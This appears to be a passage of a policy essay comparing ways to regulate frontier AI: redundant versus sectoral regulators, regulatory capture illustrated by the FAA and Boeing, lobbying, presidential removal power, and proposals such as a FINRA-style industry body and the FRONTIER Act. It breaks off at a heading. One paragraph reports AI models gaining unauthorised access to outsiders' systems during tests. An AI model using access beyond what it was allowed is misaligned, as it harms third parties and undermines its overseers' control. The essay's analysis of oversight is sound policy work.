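Martin Landau, a political scientist at Berkeley, argued in 1969 that overlapping agencies can make government more reliable, as backup systems do for an aircraft, although people usually think overlap is wasteful. An organisation can be safer than any of its parts, as long as the parts do not all fail together.

Suppose each regulator misses 30 percent of the hazards it examines (an invented figure). If three regulators each examine every hazard and make their mistakes independently, all three would miss only 2.7 percent of hazards (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

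Sectoral regulation usually divides hazards among agencies instead, which leaves some with no regulator. Having more agencies does not help if none of them checks another's work. Suppose that 20 out of 100 hazards have no regulator, and that each agency misses 30 percent of the hazards it examines. Together the agencies miss those 20 plus 24 of the other 80, or 44 percent in total. A single regulator with the same miss rate that examined all 100 would miss 30 percent.

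The 2.7 percent figure is also unreliable, because regulators often make the same mistakes. They may trust the same test, hire people with the same training or rely on the same report from a developer. In the next table, which again uses invented numbers, each regulator still misses 30 percent of hazards, but all three miss some of those hazards for the same reason.

| Hazards that all three miss for a shared reason | Total that gets past all three |
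|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 11.0% |
| 20% | 20.2% |
| 30% | 30.0% |

In the 10 percent row, every regulator misses the same 10 hazards out of 100 because of a shared mistake. Each regulator also misses 20 of the other 90, but all three miss only about one of those 90. The shared mistake therefore accounts for almost all the undetected hazards, and a fourth regulator using the same methods would barely reduce their number.

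Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems, all during tests built by the same evaluation partner. The models had been told they had no internet connection, but a configuration error had given them one. If several regulators had bought tests from that partner, they could all have repeated the error.

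Assessors can also share errors because they all rely on developers' money. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres to do the assessments, which would remove that source of error, but scientists at several centres might still use the same flawed test.

People may also take less care when they think a colleague will catch their mistakes. The political scientist Scott Sagan raised this objection in a 2004 article about guards at nuclear sites. If three regulators each became careless enough to miss half of all hazards, all three would miss 12.5 percent of them, even if their errors were independent.

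The same arithmetic applies to a specialist working alongside sectoral regulators. Twenty of the 100 hazards still have no sectoral owner, but the specialist examines all 100 and misses 30 percent, including six of those 20. The sectoral regulators miss 24 of the other 80, and the specialist catches all but about seven of those. The share of hazards missed falls from 44 percent to about 13 percent. About 14 points of that drop come from examining the hazards without an owner, and about 17 come from checking the others a second time. The improvement would be smaller if the specialist and the sectoral regulators tended to miss the same hazards.

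### Who has the staff and the money?

In Britain, AISI has far more resources for AI work than existing regulators do, although the published figures count different things. AISI had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025 and more than 100 technical staff. The government's £10 million for AI expertise in 2024 was for existing regulators in general, and would have come to £1 million each if divided among only ten of them. The Commons science committee called the sum "clearly insufficient" in May 2024.

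Some regulators already have AI expertise. Ofcom, which oversees broadcasting, telecoms and online safety, has reported having about 60 AI experts. Smaller regulators cannot easily match that, and even Ofcom's experts mostly work on subjects such as harmful content.

In the United States, the specialist body, CAISI, is also poorly funded. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2026, about one percent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's annual budget. The FTC had about $426 million in 2024, but that had to pay for all its competition and consumer protection work. In 2025, the health department planned to cut about 3,500 jobs at the FDA. The NSA certainly has more money and expertise, though its budget is secret.

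The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but fewer were available to examine frontier models because the office also promoted AI and coordinated policy.

Anthropic's search for other incidents shows how much work it can take to find them. Its first scan covered about 141,000 test records and missed one of the four cases. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and used its Claude model to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. A medicines regulator with a handful of AI specialists could not repeat such a search, and AISI would probably need the developer's help. Arnold and Llerena expect American states to need outside auditors for similar reasons. They also warn that some state laws limit what officials can share about internal models, even with federal agencies that might understand the information better.

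Hiring a few AI experts at every regulator would be expensive, because the regulators would compete for the same people, and each group would still be small. A central team can hire a specialist in biological weapons and another in containment, and both can work on every model. This is the best practical argument for having one team examine models.

### What a specialist regulator would miss

A team that understands models can still misjudge what happens when people use them. In a 2025 study, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave nearly 1,300 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what they should do. The AI models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people without them. Users left out important details and did not always follow good suggestions. An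 evaluator who tested only the models would have confidently recommended them. Those models are now old, but better ones would still need testing with patients.

Nurses who receive too many false alarms start to ignore them, so an AI tool that detects more illness in a laboratory can be less useful on a hospital ward. A medical regulator has seen this with other equipment, but an AI specialist might count the extra alarms as a safety improvement.

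An AI model that is safe for each bank customer can still put the market at risk. If many banks use it to decide when to sell assets, they may all sell at once and cause the crash they were trying to avoid. The Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, warned in 2024 about firms acting alike in this way. Testing the model in isolation would not reveal how many banks depend on it or how much they have borrowed.

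Electricity grid operators have to balance supply and demand continuously. A model that forecasts demand well on an average day may be dangerous if its worst errors come during a heatwave, when operators have little spare power. The grid's regulator would know to test the model on heatwaves first.

A specialist regulator could cause harm by acting on a real danger. The export controls in June cut off Anthropic's customers at short notice. If a hospital had relied on one of the disabled models for emergency triage, or a grid operator had relied on one to run its control room, withdrawing it could have been more dangerous in the short term than the model's fault. The officials who regulate hospitals and the grid are best placed to compare those risks.

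## Which arrangement is easier to capture?

AI developers would probably find a dedicated AI regulator easier to influence than a medicines or banking regulator, because it would deal with only a handful of companies and depend on them for much of its information. But sectoral regulators may favour the industries they already oversee, and they are easier to mislead about AI. The best-documented warning about specialist regulators comes from aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking of the 737 MAX. In the United States, both kinds of regulator also answer to a President who can dismiss their leaders.

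### What counts as capture?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A government can keep new companies out of a market, which established companies cannot lawfully do themselves. Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek this protection. He pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, had not let any new airline onto the main routes since 1938. Consumers lose from such rules, but each one loses too little to organise against them, while a few producers each gain a lot. ProMarket (2021) traces this point about consumers and producers to the economist Mancur Olson.

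Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, roads were better, and railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited loads to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one and so did not compete with the railway.

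The Texas and Louisiana rules are hard to explain without the railways' influence, but the national pattern is weaker evidence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that researchers since Stigler have too often treated an industry's gains as proof that it captured the regulator. They want a claim of capture to include three things:

- an account of the public interest that critics could challenge and show to be wrong
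- evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
- evidence that the industry intended this change and did enough to cause a good part of it.

Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the aims Congress wrote into a statute can serve as the measure of the public interest.

Few cases meet this standard. In 1892, the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would increasingly "take the business and railroad view of things". The letter only records a prediction by one lawyer with a stake in the matter, though writers have quoted it ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board is probably the closest American example, but they find gaps in the evidence even there.

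They also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, the industry's influence makes regulation less useful, but the public is still better off with regulation than without it. Under strong capture, the public would do better with no regulation or a completely new regulator. A government that expects weak capture therefore still has good reason to regulate.

### Which regulator should be more vulnerable?

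*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists conditions that make capture more likely: fast innovation, companies that know much more than their regulator, and concentrated resources. Frontier AI has all of them. A dedicated regulator would deal constantly with the same five to ten companies, hire many of its experts from them and need their help to understand unreleased models. Its officials might also hope to work for these companies later.

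A medicines regulator hears from drug makers, hospitals, doctors and patients, so an AI developer is only one voice among many. But officials who give AI little attention may accept whatever the developer tells them. They may also be too close to the sector they regulate. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that groups whose work AI threatens, including those in healthcare, finance and law, would pressure a central AI regulator. That pressure could be even stronger at agencies that have worked with those groups for decades. For example, a health regulator might block a safe AI tool to protect doctors from competition.

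American Compass, a conservative think tank, expects independent agencies to be harder to capture if they have a clear mission, their own funding and competitive pay. This is nearly the opposite of R Street's prediction about single-industry regulators. A new agency could have these features from the start, but existing agencies are difficult to redesign. According to *Agency Hygiene* (2010), Congress will probably take a long time to reform agencies that industry has already captured.

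Researchers could best settle the disagreement by comparing how the two kinds of regulator treated the same companies, ideally before and after a government moved a duty from one to the other. They could check whether a regulator's managers overruled their technical staff after a company complained, or whether new rules hurt small rivals more than large companies. They would also have to distinguish capture from neglect, such as a bank examiner ignoring AI for lack of time.

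Consumer finance comes closest to a direct comparison between a specialist regulator and existing agencies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has been tougher than the agencies that previously did its work, which is evidence against the idea that specialists are always easier to capture. But the bureau also had new laws to enforce, which may explain some of the difference.

### How the FAA came to rely on Boeing

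The FAA would be a sectoral regulator for any AI used in aircraft, but it is the specialist regulator for the aircraft themselves. Boeing is the only American company that makes large airliners, so its relationship with the FAA resembles the one a leading developer might have with a dedicated AI regulator.

Since 1958, federal law has let the FAA delegate some aircraft certification work to private individuals. An airliner has far too many parts for government engineers to check them all. For decades, the FAA appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers to do some of this work, and they dealt directly with FAA staff. A 2005 rule let companies manage the system themselves. When Boeing began doing so in 2009, it chose the employees who would act for the FAA, and they reported to Boeing managers. By the time of the 737 MAX crashes, there were about 1,500 of them, and an FAA office of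 roughly 45 people oversaw their work.

In October 2018, about three weeks before the first MAX crash, Congress told the FAA to delegate even more. A law that manufacturers had lobbied for directed the agency to hand over to a company all the functions in its approved procedures, unless safety or the public interest required otherwise.

### What investigators found about the 737 MAX

The crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and let it move part of the tail much further. Important FAA officials did not know about this change when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

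After investigating for about 18 months, the House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a 2012 simulator test, a delay he found would have been catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure.

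The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own engineers in disputes over protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris and over lightning protection on the 787. These decisions are better evidence of capture than the MCAS approval, because safety was the FAA's legal duty, its experts thought the designs were not safe enough, and managers changed course after Boeing objected. The managers may have honestly disagreed with the engineers, so even these cases do not fully prove intent and effect.

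Boeing misled the FAA about MCAS, and in January 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the agency. Deceiving a regulator is different from capturing it, but a regulator that has delegated most of its checking is easier to deceive.

The FAA also acted slowly when it had better information. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem. The FAA sent pilots new instructions and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China and then dozens of other countries grounded the MAX before the United States did. Their regulators depended less on Boeing, which may have made it easier for them to act, though the FAA said it was waiting for data that linked the two crashes.

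American flying remained safe overall under delegation. From February 2009 to January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. If Boeing captured the FAA, the capture was probably weak by Carpenter and Moss's definition, since abolishing the FAA would surely have made passengers less safe.

### What has changed since the crashes

In December 2020, Congress passed a law that partly reversed the shift towards companies. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer chooses to act on the agency's behalf. Manufacturers must disclose important safety information about systems such as MCAS, and their managers may not interfere with employees who do the FAA's work. The FAA also cannot delegate the review of some new safety-critical features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond.

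These reforms were mainly about aircraft design. In January 2024, a panel blew off a new MAX in flight because Boeing workers had not put back the bolts that held it in place. The FAA capped MAX production at 38 a month and sent more inspectors to the factories. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, mainly blamed Boeing but also found the FAA's oversight ineffective.

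The FAA has since described a clear case of the pressure that Congress had tried to stop. In September 2025, it proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, partly because a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague acting for the FAA to approve an aircraft that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. The colleague refused, and the FAA learned what had happened, which suggests that its oversight had improved. That month, the agency let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some new aircraft, every other week.

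Frontier AI regulation already depends heavily on company employees, because developers do most of the testing of their own models. The FAA at least started with its own engineers and long-established technical standards. A new AI regulator would have to hire engineers and develop standards while relying on developers' tests.

### How AI companies influence policy

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), asking which outcomes would count as capture and how the American AI industry tried to bring them about. The experts mainly worried about having no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. The table lists the channels of influence they mentioned most often.

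| Channel | How it works | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies influence which problems policymakers discuss | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby and try to persuade officials directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund or otherwise influence researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Companies control what officials learn about their products | 9 |
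| Cultural capture through status | Officials defer to prestigious people in the industry | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence news coverage | 7 |

The study is now old for AI policy, and it records what a small group of experts believed. A channel mentioned by 15 experts is not necessarily stronger than one mentioned by seven. The study also does not show that companies changed a particular decision, so it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard. It is more useful as a guide to where a regulator might be vulnerable. Few of these channels require a regulator to exist, since companies can influence legislators, researchers and journalists before anyone creates one.

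New York's RAISE Act is a more recent example. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that dropped the ban and reduced the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

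The industry tried to change this policy, and the policy then moved in the direction the industry wanted. But the governor may also have wanted rules closer to California's, and elected legislators agreed to the changes. If this was capture, it happened before the new office opened, and a different choice of regulator would not have prevented it.

### Lobbying, jobs and pay

AI developers have become much more active in Washington since the interviews. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, about $1.8 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to about $3 million over the same period. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, although much of that went to other issues.

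The industry has also put much larger sums into elections. In August 2025, investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million in commitments, to oppose state AI rules they considered too strict. It soon targeted Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. This disagreement among developers could help a regulator check one company's claims against another's. Developers might still all favour rules that large companies can afford more easily than small ones.

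People move between developers and the public bodies that test their models. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, later joined Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK's AISI, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded AISI, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. The British body that reviews former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government for them, and he said he would give his pay to charity.

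None of these moves proves that anyone made a biased decision. A testing body that refused to hire from developers would rule out many of the people best able to find faults in their models. But developers' higher pay gives officials a reason to stay on good terms with possible employers. AISI has advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 a year, while Anthropic has advertised research jobs at more than $300,000, often with shares as well. Sectoral regulators have the same problem when they hire AI experts, but those experts usually have less power over developers.

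### Who saw the unpublished American framework?

In August 2026, the White House showed its unpublished review framework to a selected group of technology companies, which generally did not include smaller or open-source developers. In September, a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology called for the framework's release. The coalition, which had more than 25 member organisations according to Stan, argued that secrecy protects the largest developers and leaves everyone else uninformed. In mid-October, Conner still listed who had access to the framework as an unanswered question.

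A company that has read the framework can prepare its tests and plan a release around the review, while a smaller rival has to guess whether the review will cover its model. Stigler would expect this advantage for established companies, but his own evidence includes a case in which regulation favored small ones. When the government set quotas for importing cheap foreign oil in 1959, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily needs, and the largest only 3.8 percent. Stigler thought regulation often benefited small companies in industries with many firms. Frontier AI has few firms, and small developers have much less political weight.

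No public evidence shows that large developers asked the White House to exclude the others. Officials may have consulted only companies whose models they expected to review, and some details of the classified tests could help attackers, but neither reason explains why the White House would withhold the whole framework. An American agency normally has to publish a draft of a binding rule and let anyone comment, a process the voluntary framework avoided. Existing agencies and the White House designed that framework, so leaving AI safety to existing agencies does not prevent favoured companies from getting special access.

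### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

Politicians can also control a regulator for their own purposes. A President might protect a friendly company, punish a critic or stop safety work that slows the industry. This differs from capture because the pressure can go against the industry as easily as for it. The two can combine, since a company that persuades the President may not need to persuade the regulator.

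Congress used to limit presidential control by making some officials hard to dismiss. Members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) served for seven years, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without giving any of these reasons. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled for the President in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overturned a 1935 precedent.

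The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President. An agency uses that power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies or sues them, so the President must be able to fire the people who run it. Chief Justice Roberts argued that this lets voters know whom to blame. Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, replied that stability and impartial administration are also constitutional values, and that a party in power could use agencies to reward allies and punish enemies. She named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies likely to lose their independence.

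The ruling left some exceptions open. On the same day, the Court upheld job protections for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's distinct history, an argument that would be hard to make for a new AI agency. The majority also accepted that an agency with no executive power might remain independent, and mentioned bodies that only investigate and provide information. Congress might therefore be able to protect the leaders of an AI testing body that reported its findings but could not punish anyone. If the body could also block a release, the protection would almost certainly fail.

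The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists other ways to limit a President's influence. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees. Congress can set procedures that an agency must follow, require a minimum number of members before it acts, or demand votes from both parties for important decisions. But these safeguards can also stop an agency from working. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 because Trump had dismissed a member, leaving too few to meet the minimum.

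Sunstein suggests that a President could publicly promise to dismiss members of an AI commission only for good cause. He admits that nobody could enforce this promise but thinks it could still be important.

A commission also offers less protection against capture than it once did. A ProMarket article on financial regulation argues for commissions over single directors because commissioners have to deliberate. But a President can now remove all the members who disagree, as Trump did at the FTC.

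### Does spreading powers over several agencies help?

Spreading powers across agencies can still slow a President who wants to stop safety work. The President would need more than the single appointment that was enough at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and more staff would have a chance to object. But the President can now dismiss all the agencies' leaders, and the Super Intelligence Force already brings some of them together.

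Having many regulators could be worse for a company that the President wants to punish. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, warned that control of all the agencies together may give a President more power than control of each one separately. He wrote that a company might survive one agency's investigation but then face a hostile rule from a second and a case before a third. An AI developer could similarly face an export restriction, a consumer protection investigation and the loss of government contracts at the same time.

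British regulators can also come under political control. In January 2025, ministers who wanted regulators to do more for economic growth replaced the chair of the competition regulator with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. The regulator was investigating the cloud computing market at the time, and Amazon was one of the largest companies in it.

Dividing powers between governments protects better against capture than dividing them between agencies under the same President. The President cannot dismiss California's elected attorney general, New York's financial regulator or the officials of the EU's AI Office. Congress could override the state laws, and the United States could threaten the EU with tariffs, but either would be harder than dismissing an official.

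## What new regulators have been proposed, and would they work?

Most American plans for a new frontier AI regulator follow one of three designs: a commission like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an industry-funded body like the one that polices stockbrokers, or an office in the Commerce Department. Congress had not passed any of them by early December 2026. The plan for a Commerce office is the most complete, and it would let the government suspend a dangerous model even if only its developer uses it. An industry-funded body could pay experts better, but it would have so few members that each could strongly influence it.

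### An AI commission

Sunstein would give his AI Regulatory Commission five members because he expects a group to deliberate better than a single head. It could investigate companies, require regular reports, make rules and impose fines. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, probably subject to court review. He suggests it might have to consider costs and benefits when it makes rules, consult the Secretaries of Defense and State in some cases, and report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of its creation.

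Sunstein has not decided whether the commission should license developers or whether AI companies should fund it. The licensing question matters more, because a developer that needs a licence has to convince the commission that its model is safe, while a commission with only emergency powers has to discover the danger itself. Sunstein also leaves open which companies the commission would cover and which responsibilities existing agencies would keep.

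*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes turning the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, into an independent agency that charges fees to the companies it regulates. The President would nominate its commissioners and the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. A board of experts could order a company to shut down a dangerous model.

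The agency would issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need the first to train a model using more than 10^25 computing operations. Companies building products on a licensed model would need the second, and would still need approval from the regulator for their sector, such as medicine or finance. Data centres would need the third if they can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. One Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15, so a site with around 100 of them would need a licence, even though it would take more than three years at full speed to train a model that crossed the first threshold. Many universities and ordinary companies would have to apply.

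ControlAI would also ban AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks and AI that improves other AI. Developers already use their models to speed up research, so the second ban would stop current work. That ban makes sense if uncontrolled self-improvement is likely and would be disastrous, but people who doubt that will find the loss of this work very hard to accept.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has also called for a body like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Critics of the NRC would expect such a body to be too cautious about safe models. Reactor licensing also relies on decades of engineering standards that AI does not yet have. And since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably could not protect the new body's commissioners from dismissal.

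### How FINRA works

Several people think a private body could avoid some of these problems. Their model is FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, formed in 2007 when the industry's own regulatory association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

A firm that wants to sell securities to the American public normally has to join FINRA and pay its fees. FINRA writes rules for its members, sets exams for individual brokers, inspects firms and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules, can rewrite them and inspects FINRA itself. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). Congress has used similar bodies for futures trading, the reliability of the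 electricity grid and horse racing.

Government supervision is also legally necessary. In 2024 a federal appeals court objected to FINRA's power to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits of the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a lower court rejected a broader challenge by the same firm, Alpine Securities, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, an opinion article in favour of the idea. An AI body likewise could not fine or ban a developer solely on its own authority.

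FINRA has had serious failures. In 2009 a committee of its own board found that the organization had missed warnings about Allen Stanford, whose fraud cost investors about $7 billion. FINRA and its predecessor had received credible complaints years earlier.

The comparison with AI is weakest on the number of member firms. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so it can expel one without hurting its budget much, and no firm can easily dominate the rest. An AI body with five to ten members would find it hard to expel any of them, and two or three companies acting together could have great influence over it.

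### The Hassabis and Treasury plans

Thomas first proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026, and Google adopted the structure in a policy paper in June. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, published his own version. Under his plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Industry would fund the body, independent technical experts would sit on its board, and the federal government would supervise it. The process would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Hassabis wanted the body working by the end of the year.

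Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a similar plan for a body that would report to the SEC. According to the report, republished in Claims Journal, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, and Trump had not yet seen it. The plan's supporters hoped to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and AI companies annoyed by the export controls in June. Nobody had publicly explained how the new body would get its money, what tests it would run or how the SEC would oversee it.

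The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX all praised Hassabis's plan. Under Stigler's theory, their praise would be a reason for suspicion, but the companies could have a more innocent motive. The government had just forced Anthropic to disable its best models and pressed OpenAI to change a release, so almost any predictable process would have looked better to them.

The administration has not announced a decision on the Treasury plan. So far it has relied on September's voluntary accord and the Super Intelligence Force, though Trump may return to the plan when the task force finishes its work in February 2027.

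### Thomas's design for an industry body

Thomas gives the fullest account of how such a body could operate. Any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10^26 operations would have to join. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them.

He would build the supervisor from CAISI, keeping it in the Commerce Department but separating it from NIST, the standards institute that houses it. He prefers this to using the SEC, which knows how to oversee private regulators but lacks the technical staff and the arrangements for secret work that tests of cyber and biological weapons require. He accepts that Commerce tends to favour industry. But he thinks any supervisor will follow the party in power now that the President can dismiss agency heads, so independence has to come from the private body's board.

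Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. The companies would elect the industry governors jointly, instead of each having its own seat. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the sitting independent governors and the industry governors. Thomas thinks this would produce governors whom companies respect, but it also gives companies a veto. If the board had ten industry governors, as FINRA's does, five could block any independent candidate by withholding their support. Over several rounds of appointments, they could keep out everyone likely to challenge them.

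The private body would write the rules, and the supervisor would approve them. To stop the companies from writing one weak set and then doing nothing, the supervisor could demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and impose its own if the body's response was inadequate. The private body would also examine developers, starting with how they select training data. Models, including those a developer kept for itself, would have to pass safety tests before use. If the body didn't enforce the rules adequately, the supervisor could impose large fines or suspend a model.

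That would close the gap existing agencies have left around internal models. It would also create a real approval stage, which no current American arrangement has.

Thomas expects good AI engineers to cost about $1 million a year each, and he would raise the money through a levy on companies that sell computing power. As a made-up example, a 0.1 percent levy on $100 billion of computing would raise $100 million, enough to pay 100 engineers if the body had no other costs. Everyone who rents computing power would share the cost, so no single developer could threaten to withhold the budget. However, Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell much of that computing power, and each develops advanced models or has a large stake in a company that does.

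A court could also weaken the board's independence. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated the board that oversees company auditors as part of the government, although Congress had set it up as a private non-profit, and made its members easier to dismiss. Thomas suggests that Congress might name the new board's first independent governors. A judge could decide that this, along with compulsory membership and legal force, makes the new board part of the government too.

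Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a government agency every advantage he wants, including high pay, industry funding and faster procedures. He prefers a private body because Congress has repeatedly let private bodies have these advantages but has never given all of them to an agency. Because his argument depends on Congress's record, a single statute giving an agency all of them would greatly weaken it.

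### Five questions for an industry-funded body

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July article from the Council on Foreign Relations, accepts that the FINRA model could be reasonable but argues that its success depends on the details. It lists five unresolved problems with the model. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, wrote the article with Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy.

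The first of these problems is independence from the companies. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare industry funding to the funding of credit ratings before 2008, when banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. A majority of public governors offers some protection, but they can gradually acquire conflicts of interest too.

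They want a stricter separation than Thomas does. AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but not for the work of defining what counts as "safe" or "tested". That seems wise, because a biased definition would affect every test, whereas outsiders can check whether equipment works. But someone else would then have to pay for the definitions, most likely Congress, which gave CAISI very little money in 2026.

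Unlike a stockbroking inspector, the body would also have early access to the models of every leading developer, which would make it an obvious target for foreign spies. If the security agencies control its findings too tightly, it could become an extension of them, but without their involvement dangerous capabilities might go unexamined. Thomas deals with part of this problem by keeping foreign companies out of the governance, but he does not explain how a private board should handle classified results that some of its governors may not be allowed to read.

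A private American body would find it harder to establish legitimacy than a government one. Officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may not want to accept its standards. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also expect the public to distrust a body that tests for weapons but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. But adding those subjects would bring back the problem of dilution, and existing agencies already have powers over employment and personal data. A narrow mission is probably better, provided that someone else covers the other subjects.

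A regulator's access to models would depend on the law. Under Hassabis's plan, a developer could refuse to submit a model until the process became compulsory, and nobody has set a date for that. Thomas's statute would make submission compulsory from the start. The high salaries he proposes would also help with the shortage of people who can test models properly.

None of the plans solves the problem of how to measure AI safety. New models quickly reach top scores on existing tests, testers often do not report how uncertain their results are, and a model can change after it passes. A private body might update its tests faster than a government agency could, but it would still have to work out what to measure.

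### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The FRONTIER Act would put a new official in the Commerce Department and leave most of the checking to private companies. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the bill's three tiers of developers, each of which also has the duties of the tiers below.

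| Tier | Which developers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any that trained, or began training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million, and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; pay for an annual audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
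| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion, and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Hire a licensed private verifier to assess the company's safety work continuously |

The tiers depend on both the model and the company. A rich start-up that sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, even if it had spent $10 billion on a powerful model for its own research. The new official could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build frontier models with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could extend the law to cover those models.

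This official, an Under Secretary for AI Security, would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, receive incident reports and license the private verifiers. Breaking the reporting, audit or verification rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that broke one of these rules for 90 days could owe $90 million, compared with at most $1 million for a single violation in California.

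The verifiers would have access to a very large developer's unredacted records at any time. They would judge whether its precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is weaker than it may sound. If a model were expected to bring benefits worth $100 billion and had a 5 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss would be $50 billion, so on a simple reading the model would pass. As with the environment, when a rule allows benefits to outweigh any loss, the result depends on who weighs them, and here the developer would be paying the verifiers to do it.

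### The power to suspend a model

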